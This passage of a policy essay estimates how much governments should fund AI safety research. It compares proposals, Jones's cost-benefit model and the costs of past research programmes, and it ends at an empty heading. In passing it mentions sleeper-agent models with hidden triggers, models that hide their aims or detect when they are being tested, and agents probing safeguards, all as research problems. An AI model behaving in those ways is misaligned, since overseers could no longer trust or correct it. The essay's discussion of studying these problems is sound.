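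The amount Bengio and colleagues are requesting for safety depends on which budget is counted and how safety is defined. US agencies outside defence spent about $3 billion on AI research and development in the 2023 fiscal year, so a third would have been about $1 billion. If only the $1.8 billion with a "core" focus on AI counts, a third would have been $600 million. If safety gets between 2% and 15% of NSF's AI funding, depending on the definition, NSF would have to raise that share about seventeenfold on the narrowest definition and a little more than double it on the broadest to reach a third. Bengio and colleagues define safety broadly, so their request is less extreme than it first sounds.

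A share has a clear advantage over a fixed sum because it rises automatically with AI spending. But a government can also meet the target by cutting other AI research. Suppose a country spends $90 million on AI research, of which $10 million is for safety. It could reach one-third by cutting the other $80 million to $20 million, without funding any new safety projects. A government that does little AI research would have to spend very little on safety, even if its citizens faced the same risks as people elsewhere.

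The same figure appeared in October 2023 in the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the meeting near Oxford, just before the Bletchley Park summit. The signatories asked leading developers to devote at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion" (full text in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). The group met in Beijing in March 2024, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the one-third share directly to the budgets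 of both developers and government funders.

These three estimates are not independent, because six of the people who signed the Oxford statement, including all four conveners, also co-wrote the paper with Hinton. The statements do show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists could agree on the figure in public, which matters if each country is waiting for others to pay. However, the scientists signed as individuals and did not commit any government to act.

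At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, the scientists replaced the earlier figure of a third with a proposal for Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. That is vaguer, but it might mean more money, because the total now includes everything that companies spend. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the funds would pay for basic safety research and for ways to check what developers and other countries say about their AI, such as secure mechanisms built into chips. The scientists wanted a wide range of governments and philanthropists to contribute, so that no single funder could compromise the research.

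### The Senate's $32 billion a year

The largest sum in any of these calls came from a bipartisan group of four US senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. On 15 May 2024 they proposed that the United States spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. According to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), this was the first recommendation in their roadmap, which gave more attention to research than to any other subject. The association represents organisations that do such research.

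The senators took the $32 billion figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that reported in 2021. Ambrose (2024) explains in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* that the commission estimated federal agencies had spent about $1 billion in the 2020 fiscal year and proposed that Congress double that amount every year for five years, which would bring it to $32 billion. The commission therefore based its target on a chosen growth rate, and the target included no separate estimate of what safety research would need.

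The Hill reported that spending was to reach this level by 2026. It would have had to grow more than tenfold in three years, from $3 billion in 2023. Schumer also said defence would need about the same amount in addition. Congress had capped ordinary spending for two of those years, so the senators asked for emergency appropriations, which Schumer had already used to fund semiconductor research and manufacturing in 2022.

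The $32 billion would have paid for much besides safety. Ambrose's priorities include data for biotechnology and robotics, regional technology hubs, science education, a test bed for discovering new materials, and overdue construction at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses US CAISI. The clearest safety item is work on AI-enhanced biological, chemical and nuclear threats, for which the Department of Energy would develop test beds and tools for evaluating models. Part of the work in NIST's own AI programmes would probably also count as safety.

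The senators did not adopt the one-third share, which would have put about $10.7 billion of the $32 billion into safety each year, nearly six times what Manifund's table suggests philanthropists will give in 2026. Citing the full $32 billion as a request for safety research overstates the safety portion by an unknown but large amount.

Schumer needed Senate committees to write the details and the House of Representatives to agree. Congress had passed no emergency package for AI research when the Democrats lost their Senate majority that November.

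### Smaller requests to the Trump administration

Advocates adapted their arguments to Donald Trump. Around the start of his second term, Judd Rosenblatt revived the idea of a Manhattan Project in *How Trump can make AI safe*, a commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Rosenblatt, the chief executive of AE Studio, a technology company that does some alignment research of its own, asked for "massively increased funding for neglected, moonshot approaches to AI alignment" but named no sum.

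Rosenblatt's main reason, a familiar one in research funding, is that if nobody knows which approach will work, paying for many different ones raises the chance that at least one does. Fifty independent approaches with a 2% chance each would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success. That chance is much lower if the approaches share a weakness, for example if none of them can detect whether a model is hiding its aims. Rosenblatt doesn't list the approaches, so it is hard to judge how independent they would be.

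For scale, he says the industry spent $200 billion on training AI models in 2024. That seems far too high for training alone and is closer to the largest technology companies' total investment in buildings and equipment that year. The figure also can't be used to estimate how much alignment research would cost.

Rosenblatt also argues that the best alignment research makes AI more capable by making it more reliable, and he wanted the project to prioritize capabilities as well as alignment. This argument probably helps persuade an administration that wants to beat China, but it weakens the case for a subsidy, since companies already have reason to pay for research that improves their products.

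In April 2025 Tim Fist of the think tank IFP told a committee of the House of Representatives that interpretability needed a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project. He suggested paying for it partly from the defence budget, since armed forces need to understand their own AI and that of their adversaries. He proposed prizes, contracts for whoever best solves a stated problem, and advance market commitments, which the United States used to get COVID vaccines quickly. Fist gave no price. The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion over thirteen years, but he compared the two projects only in ambition. The federal research agencies that the committee oversees had offered just over $60 million in prizes of all kinds in 2024, so even a modest version would have been a large step for them.

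*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, makes a similar case by comparing two forecasts. AI companies thought they might need five to ten years to understand reliably what happens inside their models, while some forecasters expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. If both were right, governments and companies would have to choose between using powerful systems they did not understand and falling behind others who used them. The memo recommends that Congress fund grants, prizes and tax credits through agencies such as NSF and DARPA, but again gives no sum. The comparison shows why the research is urgent, but not how much faster it would go with more money.

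Agencies need a test of success before they can pay for results, whether through prizes or promises to buy, and the memo concedes that it may be too early for standard measures of interpretability. It also suggests that agencies should favour interpretable AI when they buy software. That might create a market for such systems without a large research budget, but agencies would still need a way to rank them.

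Another memo for the same think tank, Kraprayoon's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (2025), proposed an AI Frontier Science Fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including its grant budget. One part would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with money, compute and time in government laboratories. The other would hire researchers for fixed terms to hand out small grants quickly. Kraprayoon modelled the scheme on existing programmes, including the Fast Grants of the COVID pandemic, but did not break the $40 million down into fellowship places and grants.

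The subjects overlap with AI security and include predicting the abilities and behaviour of large models, protecting chips and trained models from theft or sabotage, and preventing failures among many AI agents working together. Kraprayoon chose them because he expected companies to neglect them.

Kraprayoon also worked out what agencies could do without new money from Congress. They could start the fellowship as a pilot of $5 million to $10 million, and move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research funds into assurance and security. Agencies outside defence spent $3 billion on AI research in 2023, so this would move $150 million to $300 million a year, less than a third of what Bengio and colleagues wanted. A government could agree to this much more easily, but the money would come out of other AI research. Kraprayoon accepted that using existing money would probably mean starting small,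 and he thought the full aims needed dedicated funding.

Kraprayoon's memo proposed that DARPA and NSF lead a consortium in which companies would supply model access and compute credits. A year later the two agencies launched AI Forge. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) describes it as a university-led research forum for national security. AI Forge closely resembles the proposed consortium, but the memo may not have caused it, since many people had been asking for such research.

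IFP also published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of sixteen project proposals covering science and security, on the grounds that AI's benefits may arrive too slowly and that industry has too little incentive to address some of AI's risks. The essays, listed in *16 concrete ambitious AI project proposals*, include one on preventing "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a hidden trigger makes them misbehave, and another on protecting American AI from attacks by other states. Others are about detecting new diseases and securing ordinary software.

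Some of the projects have made progress. IFP reports that Herbie Bradley, who proposed a large effort to remove a common kind of flaw from open-source software, won grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore setting up a nonprofit to do it. A bill is also being drafted based on The Replication Engine, a plan for using AI to check published research. Both could be useful, but neither is a government grant for making AI systems themselves safe.

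### Calls without a price in 2026

The scientists behind the one-third share later focused their requests to governments on particular dangers. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai called for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design, according to aisafetychina's *World AI Conference Recap*. In April 2026 the scientists met in London to discuss AI-enabled attacks. Their full statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories asked governments to "fund sustained safety research" to strengthen safeguards against using AI to make biological weapons. They also wanted public investment in critical digital infrastructure, such as replacing old systems and rewriting vulnerable software. They named no sum or share for either.

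The London statement recommends both research and protection that governments could buy straight away. Rewriting a hospital's old software makes it harder to attack, but does little to make an AI model safer. A government could spend a great deal on these recommendations and still fund very little AI safety research, so it matters what any future "AI safety package" would pay for.

A meeting in Singapore the following month produced a broader agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Its more than a hundred contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. Singapore organised the meeting to encourage public and private investment in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. According to the executive summary, AI investment in 2026 is on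 course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, but the summary doesn't say how much should go to safety. Seven of the fourteen steering committee members had co-written the paper that proposed a third.

The agenda is more useful for deciding where money would help. Casper and Mindermann consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature and think companies mainly need to adopt common standards, so more research grants would probably achieve little there. Researchers still lack reliable methods for models that can detect when they are being tested and for models that anyone can download and modify. The contributors also warn that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them, since existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

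On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the year's most prominent appeal to government, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It did not request a research budget. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By Willison's count, the number of signatories later rose to 1,324. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

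The signatories worried that automating AI research might make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and they thought competition would stop any one company or country from slowing down alone. Their single request, in the letter Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was for Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down at once, and they named no sum, agency or research programme.

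Developing technical tools would take some research. If two countries agreed to limit their training runs, each would need a way to check the other's data centres without learning its secrets. Participants at the Venice meeting had wanted the funds they requested to pay for methods of this kind, so the two requests overlap. But governance tools also include treaties, inspectors and laws, and a government could do everything requested in the letter without spending anything on interpretability or alignment.

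When the letter came out, the US government could already hold up individual models, with few clear rules. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The signatories wanted a way to slow all frontier AI development, including at companies in other countries. Their support is good evidence that many people who build AI want governments to prepare for dangerous acceleration, but it doesn't show how much public money safety research should get.

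The table lists the calls by date. "Safety alone" includes AI security and research on governing AI, because most of these proposals do not separate them from safety.

| Call | Date | Sum or share | Period | Purpose | Safety alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAI (Hammond) | May 2023 | Several billion dollars | Not stated | Secure data centres, experimental models, interpretability | No, also government computing |
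| Salon | May 2023 | Possible $1 billion prize; no total | One payment | A complete solution to alignment | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues | October 2023 | At least a third of AI research budgets | Continuing | Safety and ethical use | Yes, including ethics |
| IDAIS, Oxford | October 2023 | At least a third | Continuing | Safety and governance research | Yes |
| IDAIS, Beijing | March 2024 | At least a third | Continuing | Safety research | Yes |
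| Senate working group | May 2024 | At least $32 billion | Each year, by 2026 | AI research of all kinds outside defence | No |
| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | "A significant fraction" of global AI research spending | Continuing | Safety and verification | Yes |
| Rosenblatt | About early 2025 | None | Not stated | Neglected approaches to alignment | No, also capabilities |
| IFP (Fist) | April 2025 | None | Not stated | Interpretability | Yes, for this proposal |
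| Kraprayoon | June 2025 | $40 million, or a pilot of $5–10 million | $40 million a year; pilot period not stated | Fellowships and fast grants | Yes |
| Kraprayoon | June 2025 | 5–10% of existing AI research funds | Not stated | Assurance and security research | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists | 2025 | None | Not stated | Interpretability | Yes |
| IDAIS, London | April 2026 | None | Continuing | Safeguards against misuse, resilient infrastructure | No, also general cyber and biological defence |
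| Casper and Mindermann | July 2026 | None | Not stated | A shared safety research agenda | Yes |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | None | Not stated | Tools for pacing AI development | Yes, but no research budget |

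## Working out how much to spend

Advocates have offered little calculation to support most of the sums they have requested. A finance ministry could work out its own figure by comparing costs and benefits, taking a share of what the AI industry spends, or looking at what earlier research programmes cost. For the United States, these methods give figures from about $1 billion to several trillion dollars a year. Only the cost-benefit method accounts for what the money would achieve, but it depends on how much a dollar of research lowers the risk, which nobody knows.

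### Costs and benefits

In the best-known calculation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates what share of national income Americans should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. The main version counts only how much people alive today value their own lives and gives no weight to future generations.

Economists measure the benefit of reducing a risk of death with the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the change would save one of them, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The think tank R Street points out that people often mistake this figure for the economic loss when someone dies. Analysts did calculate it from future earnings in the 1960s and 1970s,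 but they now use what people will pay to reduce a risk.

Jones values a statistical life at $10 million, in line with common practice in American agencies. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025, so Jones's figure is somewhat low.

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to one person. That is more than the American economy produces per person in a year, about $85,000. But the $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and people could pay it gradually. The payments would be $5,000 a year over 20 years, or about 6% of income per person, and about 12% over ten years.

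This assumes that people would pay a hundred times as much to avoid a 1% risk as to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000. They may not, since nobody can keep paying in proportion as the risk grows. As a check, Jones points to the COVID pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He admits there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

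The $100,000 is also the most a person would pay to remove the risk completely. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth only $1,000 per person. Jones therefore needs to know how far spending lowers the risk, and builds a model that includes this effect.

In the model, a typical person lives through a dangerous period of ten years and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. The best budget satisfies this condition:

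u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the welfare a person loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption (c). On the right, −δ′(x) is how much that dollar lowers the risk when spending is already x. V is the value of the life that follows, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more. If the left side is larger even for the first dollar, the best budget is zero.

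The other part of the model describes how the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones chose these values as plausible and did not estimate them from any record of safety research.

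With these numbers, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That is about $4.9 trillion a year for the United States today, and it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table gives Jones's results when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best budget (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
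| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count for as much as one more present population | 29.5 |

The best budget first rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. If spending hardly works, most of it is wasted, and if it works very well, a smaller amount is enough.

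Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best budget was zero in only 13% of runs.

In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones puts the minimum at 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and says "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That minimum is about 170 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The model covers any spending that reduces the risk, so the minimum is not for research alone.

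### A problem with the model's arithmetic

Jones's percentages are hard to reconcile with his own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. After allowing for age and discounting, Jones values a life at about 120 years of average consumption, which the model treats as equal to GDP. The benefit is a third of 1% of 120 years, or about 0.4 years of GDP, which is about a quarter of the cost.

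The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income in ten-year blocks but values a life in single years, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. If both are in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline brings a benefit worth about 42 cents, and the best budget is zero. The simulations solve the same equation, so their averages would fall too. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, but he does not mention the mismatch.

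Large spending can still be justified after the correction if the risk is higher. With Jones's other baseline assumptions unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A government that accepts those estimates could therefore justify a very large budget, while one that puts the risk at 1% would need better evidence that the spending works.

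For budgets of a few billion dollars, it is easier to ask how far a programme would have to lower the risk of death to pay for itself. About 340 million people live in the United States. If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. A $10 billion programme would therefore break even if it lowered the risk by about 3 in a million. On Jones's baseline curve, $10 billion would lower it by only about 1 in a million, so the programme would not break even, though it would if the research were three times as effective.

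The first few billion dollars could easily be more than three times as effective as the curve suggests, because the best projects usually get money first and the curve describes spending on the scale of a whole economy. The money could also achieve nothing. Both outcomes are plausible, and the calculation cannot establish which is more likely, but it does show that quite a small effect would justify the spending. The effect needed would be smaller still if American taxpayers were willing to count the benefits to people in other countries.

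A second economic model has the same gap. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the risk is about 1%. They conclude that the world underinvests in safety and alignment research on a "colossal" scale. But their calculation assumes that society gets complete certainty that AI will not cause a catastrophe in return. No research programme can offer that, so the 10% is a ceiling on what safety is worth and gives little guidance on how much research to fund.

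### A share of AI spending

A finance ministry may find it simpler to compare safety funding with what companies spend on AI. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. A week later, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that four companies planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for the year: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

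The extra money for the institute is about 0.02% of that, or $1 for every $4,600. If it has to last several years, the annual share is even smaller.

The ratio shows how little public money there is, but the two sums pay for different things. Capital spending buys data centres, chips and other infrastructure that a company will use for years, much of it to serve customers. The institute's money pays for research and testing, and a large part of it goes on salaries. Some of the $740 billion will also support safety research, because safety researchers at AI companies use the same chips as their colleagues.

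A developer's compute bill is closer to a research budget, though still not the same. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines how a laboratory could divide its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In its main example, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45% respectively. Gan notes that, according to one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that is typical, developers devote much more of their compute to research and internal work than the example assumes, and the safety share should be measured against that larger total.

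Even if the total is right, someone has to choose what percentage of it to spend on safety. Bengio and colleagues chose a third to balance safety with capabilities. A lower precedent is the Human Genome Project, whose two funding agencies set aside 3% to 5% of their genome budgets to study its ethical, legal and social consequences, according to the US Department of Energy's *Budget* page for the project. Neither figure was based on an estimate of how much harm the money would prevent.

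Gan's model relates the share devoted to safety to the risk of catastrophe, which a simple ratio cannot do. It measures how much service customers lose to safety research. The main scenario, also used in Gan's model of racing laboratories, lasts 18 months and starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in that time, about two months' worth, and the laboratory uses the compute for safety, most heavily at the start. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

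The timing result is more useful to a government than the sizes of these effects, which are again only illustrative. In Gan's baseline, safety research does more good early on because its findings protect people for the rest of the dangerous period. So two budgets of the same size could have quite different effects, depending on how soon the research happens.

A safety budget set as a fixed share of company investment would also be unstable. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. But four of the five largest spenders (the four above and SpaceX) spent more cash than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and investors were already nervous. If the companies cut back, the safety budget would shrink even though the models they had already built would be just as dangerous. Tying the budget to a rolling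 average of investment would reduce this problem.

### What past programmes cost

Advocates often compare AI safety with the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The most useful way to compare spending is as a share of GDP at the time, since a billion dollars was a much larger share in 1945 than it is now. The table applies each programme's share to today's US GDP of about $31 trillion.

| Programme | Total or annual cost | Share of GDP in the peak year | Equivalent for the US today |
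|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion at the time | 0.4% | About $120 billion a year |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion at the time | 0.4% | About $120 billion a year |
| US energy technology research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion in 2008 dollars | 0.1% | About $31 billion a year |
| Human Genome Project (US share), 1990–2003 | $3.7 billion at the time | About 0.004% | About $1.2 billion a year |
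| CERN, 2026 | 1.23 billion Swiss francs a year from member states | About 0.006% (British contribution) | About $1.8 billion a year |

The figures in the first three rows come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The shares for the Human Genome Project and for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are rough calculations from their budgets and national GDP. CERN's row gives this year's share because its share has no single peak.

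Estimates of what Apollo would cost today depend on which spending is counted and how it is converted. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* counts all of NASA's spending at Apollo's peak, around 0.8% of GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year now. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* includes buildings, salaries and overheads, and puts the whole programme at $25.8 billion in the money of the time. That is $264 billion in 2019 dollars after adjusting for inflation, but $641 billion as the same share of the 2019 US economy. Advocates of AI safety funding can therefore choose the conversion that better supports the budget they want.

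The Human Genome Project was small compared with the others. Its American funding peaked at $437 million in 2003. Tim Fist proposed to Congress a genome project for interpretability, which would cost about $1.2 billion a year at the same share of GDP. Philanthropists already expect to give more than that to all AI safety research in 2026. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, lists a British contribution of 185.7 million Swiss francs for 2026, or about £175 million. That single year's contribution is more than the entire funding increase for the AI Security Institute.

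Past spending shows that a country can afford a programme of a certain size, but not that the next programme needs the same amount. The Manhattan Project cost fifteen times its early estimate of about $148 million. Its managers could keep asking for more money because they were at war and could tell whether they were getting closer to a bomb.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with energy research because politicians in the 2000s wanted a Manhattan Project for energy. It found two important differences. The earlier projects each had one clear goal, while energy research had to deliver technologies that were diverse, profitable and clean, and those aims sometimes conflicted. The government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, but new energy technology depended on private companies and households choosing to buy it, and many did not.

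AI safety research is closer to the energy case. Its goals range from stopping AI-assisted attacks to finding out whether a model has hidden aims, and success in one may contribute nothing to another. AI companies would have to adopt most of the results, and they may not if the methods are expensive or make their products worse. The energy programmes' peak share of GDP would be about $31 billion a year today, almost exactly what the four senators wanted for AI research of every kind. But many people considered that energy research less successful than the other two programmes, so it is an odd model for funding AI safety.

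The history of US energy research offers a warning. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the government supported large demonstration projects, partly through the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was meant to back plants too risky for industry. Critics thought many of these projects were too elaborate and had too little connection to existing research or to the market. The corporation closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and political support disappeared. Spending on energy technology rose sharply and then fell quickly, as it had for the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Scientists who retrain for AI safety during a boom would have reason to worry that their funding will fall in the same way.

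### Whether the field can use the money

The main objection to a very large budget is that the field could not spend it well. A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can use productively in a year, given its people, ideas and equipment. Above that level, extra money mostly raises salaries or pays for weaker projects.

The price of a research team under AI Forge, the American programme for universities, gives a sense of the scale. At about $1.5 million per team per year:

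- The $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to give in 2026 would pay for about 1,200 teams.
- A third of the senators' $32 billion would pay for about 7,100.
- Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP would pay for more than 200,000.

The three leading machine learning conferences accepted 2,328 safety papers over eight years. Jones's minimum would pay for almost ninety teams a year for each of those papers. That much money could not all be spent on safety research any time soon, but some could go on secure data centres, protection against AI-made viruses, or compensation for developers who slow down.

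The size of the present workforce depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Olson roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which implies a few hundred people. ETO's 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 must have involved many thousands of authors, most of whom probably spent only part of their time on safety. A government that wants more work on fairness or robustness can draw on ETO's larger group, but the number of people who can study deception in frontier models is closer to Olson's estimate.

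New researchers also need supervisors. Suppose 500 people can lead a safety project, each can train two newcomers at a time, and training takes three years. If every newcomer then becomes a supervisor, there will be 1,500 supervisors after three years, 4,500 after six and 13,500 after nine. The field would not have enough supervisors for 7,100 teams until between the sixth and ninth year, however much money it received in the first. These numbers are invented, and real growth could be faster, because experienced scientists from other parts of machine learning, security or statistics may need only months of preparation. It could also be slower, because AI companies hire many of the best newcomers before those newcomers train anyone else.

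Recent growth in funding suggests that the limit is not fixed. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled in 2025 and are on track to more than double again in 2026. The Human Genome Project's American budget also grew quickly at first, from $28 million in 1988 to $135 million in 1991, but it never doubled in a single year, and it took another twelve years to slightly more than triple.

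This is good evidence that funders can find organisations to fund, but weaker evidence that the field is using the money well. Three grants, to Resolution, Epoch AI and Redwood Research, account for nearly $300 million. An established organisation can accept a grant of that size quickly, but it still has to hire people, often from other safety groups. More government money could then move researchers between employers without producing much more research. Results from the 2026 grants will take a year or two to appear.

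Comparing the weakest proposal a fund accepted with the strongest one it rejected is a better test of unmet need than counting rejections. If reviewers can barely separate the two, the fund should grow. If there is a clear drop in quality, the fund is already supporting most of the good proposals it receives, and money for training would do more good than another round of grants. The rejection rate doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good. If a fund supports 100 of 1,000 proposals, the other 900 may include 50 excellent ones or 500, so the rate alone is not evidence that ten times the budget would be well spent.

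### Compute and research by AI

Advocates of larger budgets can reasonably argue that the shortage of people need not limit spending, because far more money can be spent on compute than on salaries. Hammond's highest estimate of the cost of training GPT-4 was $200 million, enough to pay more than 130 AI Forge teams for a year. A small group that trained a series of large models only to study how they fail could spend billions without hiring many more people.

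Money for compute still has limits, because somebody has to design experiments that justify the cost, and studying the most capable closed models requires permission as well as chips. Compute is also scarce. Gan cites a statement by Anthropic that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If a government buys compute in a tight market, part of its budget will go towards outbidding other users, which raises prices, including for academics. This favours ordering capacity early and in stages. The effect on prices would matter less if the government required companies to give up some of the compute they already have.

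AI systems might also do much of the research themselves. A government could then buy the work of thousands of AI agents running experiments day and night, and the number of trained humans would matter much less. The evidence from 2026 is strongest for tasks with a clear definition of success. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, for instance, covered only well-specified tasks. In a small example of AI doing research, Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text for the paper on compute, then checked all the output and took responsibility for it.

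Open-ended research is harder to hand over to AI agents because someone has to choose the question and judge the answer. Gan did both. In some parts of safety research, agents can test their own work. An agent looking for ways around a model's safeguards can check whether each attempt worked, and a computer can check a mathematical proof. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model has hidden aims, least of all for a model that can detect when it is being tested. An agent could produce a thousand plausible papers on that question, but experts would still have to find the mistakes. Agents from the same family as the model under study may also share its faults.

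So AI agents would relieve the shortage of programmers and experimenters before they relieved the shortage of good judges. Suppose each of the 500 supervisors in the earlier example could direct ten projects run by agents instead of training two newcomers. The field could immediately run 5,000 projects, close to the number of human teams it would otherwise take more than six years to build. But if the supervisors stopped training people, there would still be only 500 of them to check the results.

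Gan's result on timing is a reason to spend early, but the shortage of supervisors is a reason to build up slowly. A government can do some of both by spending its first large sums on compute and on research whose results machines can check, while paying to train people for other kinds of safety research later. It could start with a few hundred million dollars a year and publish in advance what would lead it to double the budget or stop, such as the quality of the proposals it turns down. The final size of the programme would remain open, and each increase would depend on evidence that none of the three methods can supply at the start.

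## Choosing how to spend it

Once a government has a first budget, it must decide who will spend it. It can hire researchers itself, give grants to universities and non-profits, put a manager in charge of several teams, provide compute, pay for finished results, or build one large laboratory. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual programmes depart from them.

| Instrument | Who decides | What the money buys | How soon work starts | Who owns the results |
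|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | A director, within limits that ministers set | Salaries, equipment, secure offices | Days, once the institute has staff; a new one may need a year | The state |
| Open grants | A review panel | Projects that applicants propose | About four months after the call opens | Usually the university or non-profit |
| Managed programme | One programme manager | Several teams working on one problem | Six months or so | Usually the teams, with a licence for the government |
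| Free compute and model access | An allocation committee, or the company that owns the model | Computing time and technical help | Weeks for rented compute, years for a new data centre | Usually the researchers, within the model owner's terms |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Judges, or a test fixed in advance | A finished result or product | Whenever competitors think it worth trying | Usually the winner or supplier |
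| One large laboratory | A board, often of member countries | Staff, buildings, data centres | A year at the very least | The laboratory, under its members' agreement |

### A government institute

Testing a frontier model before release requires people who can start as soon as the model is ready. They may have only a week or two, and they may need to see company secrets or classified intelligence on how hostile states would use the model. Permanent staff can do this, and they can apply what they learn from one model to the next. The state can also keep dangerous findings secret, but it could hide embarrassing ones too, which is a good reason to include a duty to publish in the institute's founding rules.

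Such institutes often struggle to hire. According to *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, the EU's AI Office had trouble attracting well-known leaders and technical experts, while Britain's institute quickly cut through the red tape. The blueprint also cites the EU's auditors on EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. EuroHPC reached only 36 staff in 2023, and blamed a shortage of specialists and of administrators to recruit them.

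### Open grants

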